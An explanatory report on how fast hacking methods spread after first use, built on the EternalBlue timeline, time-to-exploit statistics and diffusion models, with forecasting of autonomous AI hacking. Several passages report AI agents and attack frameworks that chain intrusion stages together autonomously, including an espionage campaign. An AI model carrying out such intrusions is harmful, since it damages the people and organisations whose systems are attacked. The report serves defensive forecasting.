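# How fast autonomous hacking ability spreads after it is first shown, and how to forecast it

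## What counts as a first demonstration, and what counts as widespread use?

Autonomous hacking is the use of an AI system to break into computers with little or no human direction. Like any attack method, it starts with a few people and may then spread to many others, a process called diffusion. The time between a method's first demonstration and its widespread use is how long people who run computer networks have to prepare. Security companies and governments have recorded for years how quickly attackers take up new software flaws. Those records are a natural starting point for estimating how fast AI hacking will spread, but whether they are a good guide is a harder question.

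Measuring the time from first demonstration to widespread use requires a date for each, and neither date is obvious. For one famous exploit from 2017, reasonable choices give answers from ten days to more than five years.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is an update that fixes it.

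Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classifies vulnerabilities by whether a fix exists. The glossary to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* defines a zero-day exploit as one that attacks a vulnerability with no fix. Once the vendor issues a fix, the vulnerability becomes an n-day, and attackers have to look for systems whose owners have not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time during which anyone can study the fix but some users still lack it.

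Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities usually get an identifier called a CVE, such as CVE-2017-0144. A vulnerability with evidence of real attacks is also called a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the firm VulnCheck each keep a list of KEVs. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be on the agency's list. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even if it only hits a honeypot (a decoy machine). Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a researcher's proof-of-concept code. Because a single attempted attack can be enough to put a vulnerability on the list, a KEV entry alone is not evidence of widespread use.

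The AI terms are newer and less settled. An AI agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. It relies on surrounding code and tooling, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls scaffolding. Scaffolding lets an attacker chain the stages of an attack together. An attack framework is scaffolding built for hacking. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC calls these programs "agentic offensive frameworks". Many of them began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and change, so its developer cannot take it back.

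### Five stages

The spread of an attack method has roughly five stages:

1. Someone shows that the method works.
2. Working code becomes public.
3. A first attacker uses it.
4. Several groups with no connection to each other use it.
5. Someone packages it so that people without much skill can use it.

For forecasting, a "first demonstration" is the earliest *public* evidence of stage 1, whether in a laboratory or a real attack. "Widespread use" begins somewhere in stage 4 or 5, depending on the definition chosen. The stages can occur in a different order, as they did with the EternalBlue exploit.

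### EternalBlue, day by day

EternalBlue attacks a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the tool and kept the flaw secret for more than five years. When the agency learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017.

On 14 April, 31 days after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and many other tools. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) records the date. Microsoft replied in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already patched most of the leaked exploits. EternalBlue was therefore already an n-day when it became public, but it still spread.

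Mass use of EternalBlue began before WannaCry, the most famous attack to use it. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint put a vulnerable machine online to catch WannaCry, and within 20 minutes a different program had taken over the machine and set it to mining cryptocurrency. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the start of that campaign to 2 May at the latest and possibly to 24 April, when payments to one of the attackers' accounts picked up. The earlier date is less certain because the researchers were not sure that their malware sample from that day spread through EternalBlue. These dates put the start of mass use 10 to 18 days after the leak.

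WannaCry followed on 12 May. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it copied itself from machine to machine. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and similar services. The patch had been available for 59 days, and the health service's own IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April. Every infected health service organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported.

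A little over a week after WannaCry, Cisco's research group Talos listed Uiwix and EternalRocks as two more kinds of malware that used the same exploit. At about the same time, on 20 May, Rapid7 (2017) announced a version of EternalBlue for Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing defences. NotPetya, destructive malware that the US government attributes to the Russian military, followed on 27 June.

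| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after patch | Days after leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 31 | 0 |
| 24 April to 2 May | The Adylkuzz mining campaign begins | 41 to 49 | 10 to 18 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| 20 May | Metasploit version | 67 | 36 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

NotPetya came 46 days after WannaCry, but it is weaker evidence of diffusion than its fame suggests. According to CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), the malware entered its victims' networks through Ukrainian tax software, and EternalBlue was only one of several ways it spread from there. Stolen passwords worked better in most cases, so NotPetya might well have been a disaster without EternalBlue.

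The stages also came out of order. The NSA had a working exploit years before any public demonstration. Some of the packaging arrived on the day of the leak, because the Shadow Brokers also released FuzzBunch, a program for managing the tools. The Metasploit version came only after two large campaigns.

The identity of the first attacker is also uncertain. In 2019 *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, said that an espionage group of the same name had been using variants of the NSA's tools since 31 March 2016, more than a year before the leak. The group's exploit relied on CVE-2017-0143, a flaw related to the one EternalBlue used and fixed in the same Microsoft patch. A date of first use is only the earliest use that someone has noticed and reported, so a later report can move it by a year.

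### Three things that can spread

EternalBlue exploits a single vulnerability, which makes it the narrowest kind of capability that can spread. A patch stops it only on machines where the patch is installed. Symantec saw attackers using Buckeye's exploit tool until at least September 2018. Microsoft had patched a flaw the tool relied on 18 months earlier, so the targets had presumably never installed the fix.

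A general technique, such as NotPetya's use of stolen passwords with ordinary Windows administration tools, is broader. No single patch can stop it because it does not depend on a single flaw. Defenders have to change how they set up their networks and who holds which passwords. This is slow work, and the technique stays useful against everyone who has not done it.

The ability to produce new exploits on demand is different again. The NSA had this ability, but the Shadow Brokers leaked only some of the exploits it had produced. Other attackers could copy EternalBlue within days, but copying it did not teach them to find new flaws, so the leak became less useful to them as more computers were patched. A patch does much less against an attacker who can find flaws, because that attacker can look for another one. Buckeye seems to have had some of this ability, since its tool combined the sibling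 flaw with a zero-day that was not in the leaked set. Microsoft patched that zero-day on 12 March 2019, and Symantec found a version of the tool apparently compiled eleven days after the patch.

Until recently, the ability to find and exploit flaws belonged mostly to skilled people, so it could spread only as fast as people learn or change employers. If an AI model can do this well enough, attackers can rent the ability or, if the model is open-weight, download it. This is the main reason to be careful with precedents like EternalBlue. Both KEV lists record individual flaws, not abilities.

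### Start, end and indicator

How long, then, did EternalBlue take to spread? It depends on what one counts:

- From the leak to the first mass campaign: 10 to 18 days.
- From the leak to the second large campaign, WannaCry: 28 days.
- From the leak to a version in a public toolkit: 36 days.
- From the patch to that same version: 67 days.
- From the NSA's discovery of the flaw to any of these: more than five years.

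Each of these measures suits a different question. March is the right starting point for measuring how long defenders had to install the patch, while the leak is better for measuring how fast criminals pick up free code. The five-year figure is relevant to secrecy, and it shows that a method can work for a long time before it becomes public.

The date when use became widespread depends on what is counted. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers, but it was a single worm, so it adds only one to the count of attackers using EternalBlue. Counting computers would put the date earlier, because Check Point's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry began. Counting groups would put it later. Proofpoint and Talos together name four malware families by late May, and a family is only a rough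 stand-in for a group. If "widespread" means ten unconnected groups, their reports do not give a date.

Two organisations can also get very different totals when counting what sounds like the same thing. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 vulnerabilities with their first evidence of exploitation in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its list that year. Much of the gap comes from coverage, as VulnCheck's entries involve 518 vendors and CISA's involve 99. VulnCheck also issued the CVE identifiers for 81 of the vulnerabilities exploited that year, so part of its total reflects its own effort to catalogue them. A forecaster who switches lists partway through, or who stays with a list whose owner has started looking harder, will see a surge that may have little to do with attackers' activity.

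Official forecasts can also be vague about what counts as widespread use. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would extend AI-enabled intrusion to a wider range of attackers by 2027. The agency defines "highly likely" as a numerical range of probability, but it doesn't say how many new attackers would make the judgement true, so nobody can really score it.

AI hacking already has more than one candidate for its first demonstration and more than one for its widespread use. One possible first demonstration is the espionage campaign that Anthropic says it disrupted in November 2025, which the company cites as a clear case of scaffolding that chained attack stages together autonomously. Another is a laboratory result that the NCSC publicised on 1 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest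 cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had planted no flaw in it for them to find. The best candidate so far for widespread use is the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026, according to Martin.

The marked rise came about ten months after the espionage campaign and three months before the laboratory result. It could precede the laboratory result because the two involve different abilities. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting that autumn, so the ability that had spread by then was automating familiar attacks. The laboratory result is about breaking into systems with no known way in, which is much closer to the ability to produce new exploits. Even the ten-month figure is provisional, because the claim of a "marked rise" includes no count of groups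 or incidents.

A forecast must be more specific for anyone to check it later. For example, a forecaster could predict the number of days from 1 December 2026 until investigators have publicly linked at least ten unconnected groups to intrusions in which an AI agent wrote an exploit that did not exist before. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and five or fifty would also work, as long as the forecaster picks the number before seeing the data.

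## How soon after disclosure are vulnerabilities attacked?

Time-to-exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's patch or publication and its first known use in an attack. It measures only one step in the spread of a method, the wait for a first attacker, but several security companies have tracked it for years. In 2026, one company put the average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin before the patch exists, while another put the median at 80 days after publication. Both figures exclude most vulnerabilities, because most are never reported as attacked.

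### How an average falls below zero

The negative figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its analysts take vulnerabilities that are known to have been attacked and calculate the mean number of days from the patch to the first known attack. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days.

| Period | Vulnerabilities in the sample | Mean time-to-exploit in days |
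|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | – | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | – | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 32 |
| 2023 | 138 | 5 |
| 2024 | 112 | −1 |
| 2025 | – | −7 (estimate) |

SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of Mandiant's research, gives the two oldest averages, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the next two. *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit* (Lammerts, 2025) gives the size of the 2024 sample, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the 2025 estimate.

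Each sample includes both zero-days and n-days. The 2023 sample had 97 zero-days and 41 n-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. Mandiant counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if the first attack came before the patch, and leaves out products that their makers no longer support.

If Mandiant's mean of 5 days covers all 138 vulnerabilities, it must include negative waits for zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers used 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and only two after more than six months. Even if every attack came at the earliest moment these bands allow, the 41 n-day waits would total about 920 days, or 22 days each. A mean of 5 days over all 138 cases would total only 690 days, so the zero-days would have to lower the total by at least 230 days,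 and probably by much more.

The average time from patch to attack can fall without any attacker getting faster if zero-days make up more of the sample. For example, if n-days were always attacked 30 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it, the mean would be −1 day with 62% zero-days and −5 days with 70%. The zero-day share did rise by about this much, from 61–62% in earlier years to 70% in 2023.

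However, a shift of that size is too small to explain a fall from 32 days to 5. The recorded waits before n-days were attacked must also have become shorter. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the vulnerabilities went more than six months before anyone saw an attack, compared with two of the 41 n-days in 2023. Part of that difference is probably real, but part of it comes from the limited time for observing attacks. Mandiant had published the 2023 results by October 2024, so a vulnerability disclosed in December 2023 had about ten months in which to be attacked and noticed, and one first attacked in 2025 could not be in the sample.

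From 2024 on, the averages are so close to zero that single cases matter. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which found zero-day attacks lasting between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. In a sample of 112, one 30-month case would lower the mean by about eight days, more than the whole drop from 2024 to 2025. Finding old traces of an attack in one company's logs can therefore change the average for the year.

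Google's count of zero-days has been fairly stable, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). If Mandiant's 2024 sample includes all 78 from that year, the zero-day share was 70% again, and a change in that share explains none of the drop from 5 days to −1.

Zero-day cases don't show how fast attackers turn a published fix into an exploit, because the attackers found or bought the flaw without any help from the patch. Lammerts, who works for a company that sells automated security testing, therefore reads too much into the negative average, which includes these cases, when concluding that defenders have lost the race to patch. The n-day waits are more useful for studying how attack methods spread, and 44% of those in the 2023 sample were longer than a month.

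Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, avoid the problem by reporting separate medians for the cases on each side of zero.

### What VulnCheck's counts add

VulnCheck instead measures from the day the CVE was published, and it covers many more cases. Its 2025 figures, from Garrity, cover that year's 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

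| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day, or CVE still unpublished | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

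The median fell from 120 days to 80 between the two periods, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that attackers are moving faster. The bands suggest a less dramatic explanation, since the share with evidence of attack within 31 days (the first two rows combined) hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026. Attacks on or before publication became less common, while attacks in the following month became more common by about the same amount.

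The larger change is among old vulnerabilities. The share of newly exploited vulnerabilities that had been public for more than a year fell from 36% in 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Having fewer old cases lowers the median even if attackers exploit new vulnerabilities no faster than before. Attackers may still have sped up somewhat in the middle of the range, but the median's drop from 120 to 80 doesn't by itself show that they are working a third faster.

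VulnCheck also groups vulnerabilities by when their CVEs were published, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days. VulnCheck compares this with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures also seem to cover only half a year, since the table above has 336 such cases for all of 2025.

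The number of new CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while new KEVs rose only 10%. The ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4%. This mostly shows that people are publishing vulnerabilities faster than attackers are starting to exploit them. The ratio does not measure the chance that a new vulnerability gets attacked, because the KEVs include vulnerabilities that are years old and many attacks on the newest CVEs are still to come. Vulnerabilities found with the help of AI do not stand out so far, with 1.3% known to be exploited.

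### Four dates that people confuse

Time-to-exploit can be positive or negative depending on the starting date. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on a mailing list in January, the vendor patches it in February, attackers begin using it in March, and the CVE is published in April. Time-to-exploit is then two months from disclosure and one month from the patch, but minus one month from CVE publication, so this n-day looks like a zero-day in the CVE records.

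jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) argues that such cases are frequent. The post criticises a website whose chart shows time-to-exploit dropping from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days. The site defines this measure in one place as the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and in another as the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The two definitions have different start and end points. CVE records can appear long after public disclosure. CVE-1999-0145, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail, had been public since 1983.

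The critic works on VulnDB, a rival commercial database, and so has a stake in the argument, but the disagreement over numbers is hard to dismiss. For 2024, the website counted 320 zero-days, while VulnDB counted 89 and Google counted 78.

VulnCheck's band for attacks on or before publication has the same weakness, and Garrity warns that not every vulnerability in it is a zero-day. The 81 CVEs that VulnCheck issued may inflate the band, since some came through a partnership with Shadowserver, an organisation that watches for attacks. If someone requests a CVE because an attack is already under way, the vulnerability automatically falls in this band. If all 81 entered the band this way, excluding them would reduce it from 29% to 22% of the total.

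Studies can also differ in the end point they use. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) measures from publication to the day CISA adds the vulnerability to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, and finds that the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. This interval depends on how quickly CISA updates its list as well as how quickly attackers act. Rapid7 also found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, high-severity vulnerabilities rose from 71 cases to 146, while VulnCheck's count of early attacks stayed flat. Both could be right if attacks shifted towards more severe flaws, but neither set of figures shows whether they did.

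### The attacks that have not happened yet

Averages for recent years have a more serious problem. Flashpoint, which owns VulnDB, reports in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* that the mean time from disclosure to first observed attack fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that attackers became 17 times faster in five years.

If these are years of disclosure, much of that fall would appear even if attackers had not changed. A vulnerability from 2020 has had more than five years to be attacked, so its wait can be five years long, while one from 2025 has had only a few months and counts toward the average only if it was attacked in that time. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the event has had time to happen.

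A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that half of the vulnerabilities that will ever be attacked are attacked on the day of disclosure, the rest are attacked at a steady rate over the next six years, and this pattern never changes. At the end of 2025, an analyst treats each vulnerability as if it was disclosed in the middle of its year and averages the time from disclosure to attack across the attacks seen so far.

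| Year | Flashpoint's mean (days) | Mean with unchanging attackers (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 745 | 480 |
| 2021 | 518 | 352 |
| 2022 | 405 | 235 |
| 2023 | 296 | 134 |
| 2024 | 115 | 55 |
| 2025 | 44 | 7 |

The assumptions are invented, and they don't prove that the method accounts for Flashpoint's whole trend. But the method produces a steep, steady decline even when attackers aren't getting faster, so the decline by itself is poor evidence that they are. A fair comparison would give every year the same follow-up period, for example by counting only attacks within 180 days of disclosure. VulnCheck's count of attacks within 31 days does this, and it shows no acceleration.

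Like an average, a median can mislead if it leaves out unfinished cases. Cyentia, a research firm, illustrates this with records of how long companies take to fix vulnerabilities. Fixes took 70 days on average, with a median of 20, but both figures exclude vulnerabilities that were still open.

### Who noticed, and when

The recorded date of a first attack can be later than the attack itself, as the Buckeye case showed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced where these dates came from for 3,756 vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date available was the day a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observations, nearly all by Shadowserver's honeypots.

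Catalogues also add old cases in bulk. CISA's list opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries, and 324 entries from Shadowserver's history arrived in one day in October 2023. In all, 1,041 of the 3,756 dates fell on days when someone listed or imported a backlog. The attacks had begun earlier, often by years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one data collector had mistakenly recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

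Listing exploited vulnerabilities late makes attackers look slower than they are and patches look earlier relative to attacks. Among vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 298 days, far above VulnCheck's 80 or 120. After excluding backlog days and ties, they could tell whether the patch or the first evidence of exploitation came first for 366 vulnerabilities. The evidence of exploitation came first for 59 of them, or 16%, compared with 70% in Mandiant's 2023 sample. Most of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's patch dates come from Red Hat and Microsoft, so the 16% is no more representative than the 70%.

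Which attacks a source observes matters at least as much. Flashpoint finds that n-days make up more than 80% of the exploited vulnerabilities it has tracked over four years, nearly the reverse of Mandiant's split. Mandiant learns about attacks partly by investigating serious break-ins, which often involve zero-days. The three vulnerabilities its investigators saw most often in 2025 all began as zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A honeypot on the open internet, by contrast, mainly records automated attacks that try known flaws on every machine they can reach.

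VulnCheck's count of exploited CVEs can grow without any change in what attackers do, because its sources and what they report keep changing. In 2025, 118 different sources were the first to report an attack on at least one vulnerability. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its users, became a source that year and by early 2026 was first to report 64 of the 495 new cases. VulnCheck added its own decoy machines in October 2025. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress websites, were first to report another 90 cases in early 2026. They had also been issuing many more CVEs for WordPress plugins, which VulnCheck thinks explains much of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024.

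Better detection can raise or lower the average measured time-to-exploit. New sensors may detect the first attack on a new flaw sooner, which shortens the measured time, but they may also detect the first recorded attack on a ten-year-old flaw, which adds a very long time to the average.

### Exploit code has been quick for a long time

Many exploits appeared soon after disclosure even before recent reports of a "collapse" in the time this takes. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) summarises a study of 14,000 vulnerabilities published between 1996 and 2006, which found that 95% of the exploits were available within a month of disclosure. In 2020 Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that the median time to publication of the exploit in that study was 2 days. The mean was 91 days because a minority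 of exploits took much longer to appear.

Tenable's more recent *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found a similar pattern among 63,862 CVEs issued from January 2024 to September 2025. Only 2.6% had public proof-of-concept code, and for 56% of those the code appeared in less than seven days. The two studies searched different places for code, so the drop from the earlier study's 4% to 2.6% may mean little. Neither study suggests that quick exploit code is new.

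Mandiant found no known attacks on 72% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or proof of concept. How hard a flaw is to exploit seems to matter more than whether exploit code is public. Attackers used a simple flaw in a WordPress payments plugin soon after an exploit came out. Attacks on a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software took much longer to begin, despite immediate publicity and several public exploits, because they had to get past layers of protection. If a lack of skill holds attackers back in cases like Fortinet's, AI could shorten the delay.

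The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that each vulnerability will be attacked, so that defenders can decide what to patch first. It grew out of the observation that attackers never use most vulnerabilities. For the original version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues studied 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 and found recorded attacks on 921 of them (3.7%) within 12 months (*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, 2019).

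To handle censoring, the study included only vulnerabilities that had been observed for a full 12 months, and ignored any attack after that. Every vulnerability therefore had the same amount of time in which an attack could be counted. The drawback is that such a study is always at least a year out of date.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that vulnerabilities with exploit code are more likely to be attacked. Attackers used 16.5% of the vulnerabilities with published proof-of-concept code, and 37.1% of those with an exploit built into one of three common attack toolkits. These are correlations, and causation can run both ways, since toolkit makers presumably prefer flaws that are worth attacking.

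The 3.7% is likely an undercount. The researchers relied on detection systems that recognise attacks on particular vulnerabilities, and the makers of those systems rarely write a separate rule for each website flaw of a common type. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version of EPSS, which learned from 6.4 million observed exploit attempts and predicted attacks over the next 30 days instead of the next year.

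### A model with room for flaws that nobody attacks

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study the time until death or relapse, properly accounts for cases whose outcome is not yet known. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each case only for as long as it was observed. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of 1,000 new CVEs in the first month. Of the remaining 990, 490 are too recent to have a second month of data, and attackers exploit 2 of the other 500 in that month. Dividing the 12 exploited CVEs by 1,000 gives a two-month risk of 1.2%. The estimator instead multiplies the monthly survival rates, 990/1,000 and 498/500, to get 98.6%, so the two-month risk is 1.4%.

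Vulnerabilities need one more adjustment, because every patient eventually dies but most CVEs never see an attack. The usual solution is to split them into two groups:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

S(t) is the share of new CVEs that still have no known attack t days after publication, and π is the share that will never have one. Among the rest, S₀(t) is the share with no known attack by day t. Over time S₀(t) falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at π. Zero-days count as attacks on day 0, so S(t) starts a little below 100%.

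VulnCheck's 2025 bands give rough values for S₀: 0.71 on day 0, 0.62 on day 31 and 0.36 after a year. For π, take 98%, so that attackers eventually use 2% of CVEs, a figure inside the range of VulnCheck's KEV-to-CVE ratios. On day 31 the model gives

S(31) = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.62 = 0.9924.

Of 10,000 new CVEs, 9,924 would have no known attack after a month and 76 would have one.

The study by Jacobs and colleagues suggests a higher risk. If 3.7% of CVEs are attacked within a year, and those make up 64% of all the CVEs that will ever be attacked, then about 5.8% will eventually be attacked.

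| Out of 10,000 new CVEs | If 2% are ever attacked | If 5.8% are ever attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked by the day of publication | 58 | 168 |
| Attacked by day 31 | 76 | 220 |
| Attacked by the end of one year | 128 | 370 |
| First attacked after more than a year | 72 | 210 |
| Never attacked | 9,800 | 9,420 |

The two columns differ by a factor of almost three, which fairly reflects the uncertainty in the base rate. The lower column fits recent data better. For the first half of 2026, 495 KEVs at a ratio of 1.4% imply about 35,000 CVEs. About 200 early attacks among those CVEs is a rate of 57 per 10,000, which would put the eventual share near 1.5%.

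Even the lower column assumes, slightly wrongly, that the ages of vulnerabilities first exploited in 2025 match the waiting times of CVEs published in a single year. Fewer CVEs came out in earlier years, so old vulnerabilities are under-represented in the 2025 list, and the true waits are probably longer. Nobody can observe π directly either. One in eight of the vulnerabilities first exploited in 2025 had been public for more than four years, so a CVE that has gone five years without an attack may still be attacked.

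The model helps show what AI might change. If vulnerability hunters publish 45% more CVEs and attackers have no use for the extra ones, π rises and the KEV-to-CVE ratio falls, even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed. This is roughly the pattern so far. If AI makes attackers faster, S₀ drops sooner. Raising the share of eventual attacks that come within 31 days from 38% to 60% would raise the number in that period from 76 to 120 per 10,000. If AI instead makes more flaws worth attacking, π falls. Doubling the share of flaws eventually attacked to 4% would raise the number attacked within 31 days from 76 to 152 per 10,000.

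Either change would show up within weeks in the number of new CVEs exploited within 31 days of disclosure, but telling the two changes apart would take years of follow-up. At the volume of early 2026, the faster attackers in this example would exploit about 315 CVEs that quickly per half-year, instead of 200. VulnCheck's figures stop in June 2026, about three months before the NCSC began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so data from the second half of the year will be the first that could show whether that rise affected the count.

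## How long does a method take to pass from the first attackers to the many?

Time-to-exploit ends at the first known attack, but the first attacker never targets most organisations. Their risk depends more on the time from first use to widespread use. Few studies have measured this, and most of them count the organisations an attack reaches rather than the attackers using it, because sensors can record a target much more easily than they can tell attackers apart.

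### Most exploited flaws stay rare

The second interval never ends for many flaws. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) covers 13,807 CVEs with recorded attacks and more than 100,000 organisations whose sensors could have detected them. Attacks on half of those CVEs never reached more than 0.02% of the organisations. Only 9.1% of the CVEs had attacks that reached more than 1% of organisations, and 4.5% had attacks that reached more than 10%.

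The 13,807 CVEs with a recorded attack were 5.8% of all published CVEs. So for every 10,000 published CVEs, about 580 had a recorded attack, 53 reached 1% of organisations and 26 reached 10%. Even those 26 may not have had many attackers, since one busy botnet could reach 10% of organisations.

Where attacks do spread, they seem to build up slowly. The seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* follows almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. For 17% of the exploited ones, sensors detected an attack on the day they received a signature, the pattern that lets them recognise attacks on that flaw. But those first days produced less than 0.2% of attack activity in the study. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability-management software, calls this a slow burn. The figure is weak evidence of a slow build-up, because attacks at a steady rate for two years would put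 0.14% of the total on each day. It does rule out most attacks typically coming in an opening burst.

### A curve for adoption

The standard model of how a new thing spreads through a population is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of household appliances. It has one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F is the share still to come. The coefficient p is the rate at which the remaining groups adopt on their own. For an attack method, the groups that do this read an advisory, study the patch and write their own exploit. The coefficient q measures imitation, and it is multiplied by F because groups have more to copy, buy or hear about when more of them already use the method.

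Solving the equation for the time at which a given share has adopted gives

t = ln[(1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F)] / (p + q).

In an invented case with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 a month, adoption starts at 1% of the eventual adopters per month. Once 10% have the method, the rate is (0.01 + 0.05) × 0.9, or 5.4% a month, and at the halfway point it is 13%. The method reaches 10% of eventual adopters after 3.7 months and 50% after 7.7 months.

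| Months until this share has adopted | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| p = 0.02, q = 0.5 (more groups start on their own) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| p = 0.01, q = 1.0 (groups copy each other faster) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

If 200 groups will eventually use the method, the first column is the time until ten of them do.

The bottom two rows reach 10% within days of each other but reach 90% almost four months apart. A forecaster who had seen only the first 20 of 200 groups would have great trouble telling whether many groups had started independently or a few had been copied quickly, and the rest of the forecast depends on which happened.

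The model also requires the number of groups that will eventually adopt the method. Nobody knows this number in advance, and for some methods it is close to zero. F can also only rise, even though an exploit loses value as people install the patch.

### What happens when a flaw becomes public

The most direct evidence on the speed of spread comes from Mitra and Ransbotham (2015). *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* examines whether the way a flaw is announced affects how attacks spread. The discoverer can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or first tell the vendor or security companies, which gives them time to prepare a fix (limited disclosure).

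Mitra and Ransbotham studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the study, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to the US government's vulnerability database. They then fitted several statistical models, including a Cox survival model, which here estimates the daily risk of a first attack for firms that have not yet had one.

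Full disclosure raised that risk. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra attribute the earlier end to faster countermeasures. Defenders protect themselves sooner when they learn of a flaw at once, and attackers move on once an exploit stops working.

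They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. That result is worth testing again now that the number of new CVEs is growing by 45% in half a year. The rest of the study may apply less well today. The alerts are almost 20 years old, and discoverers choose how to announce a flaw, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in ways the database doesn't record.

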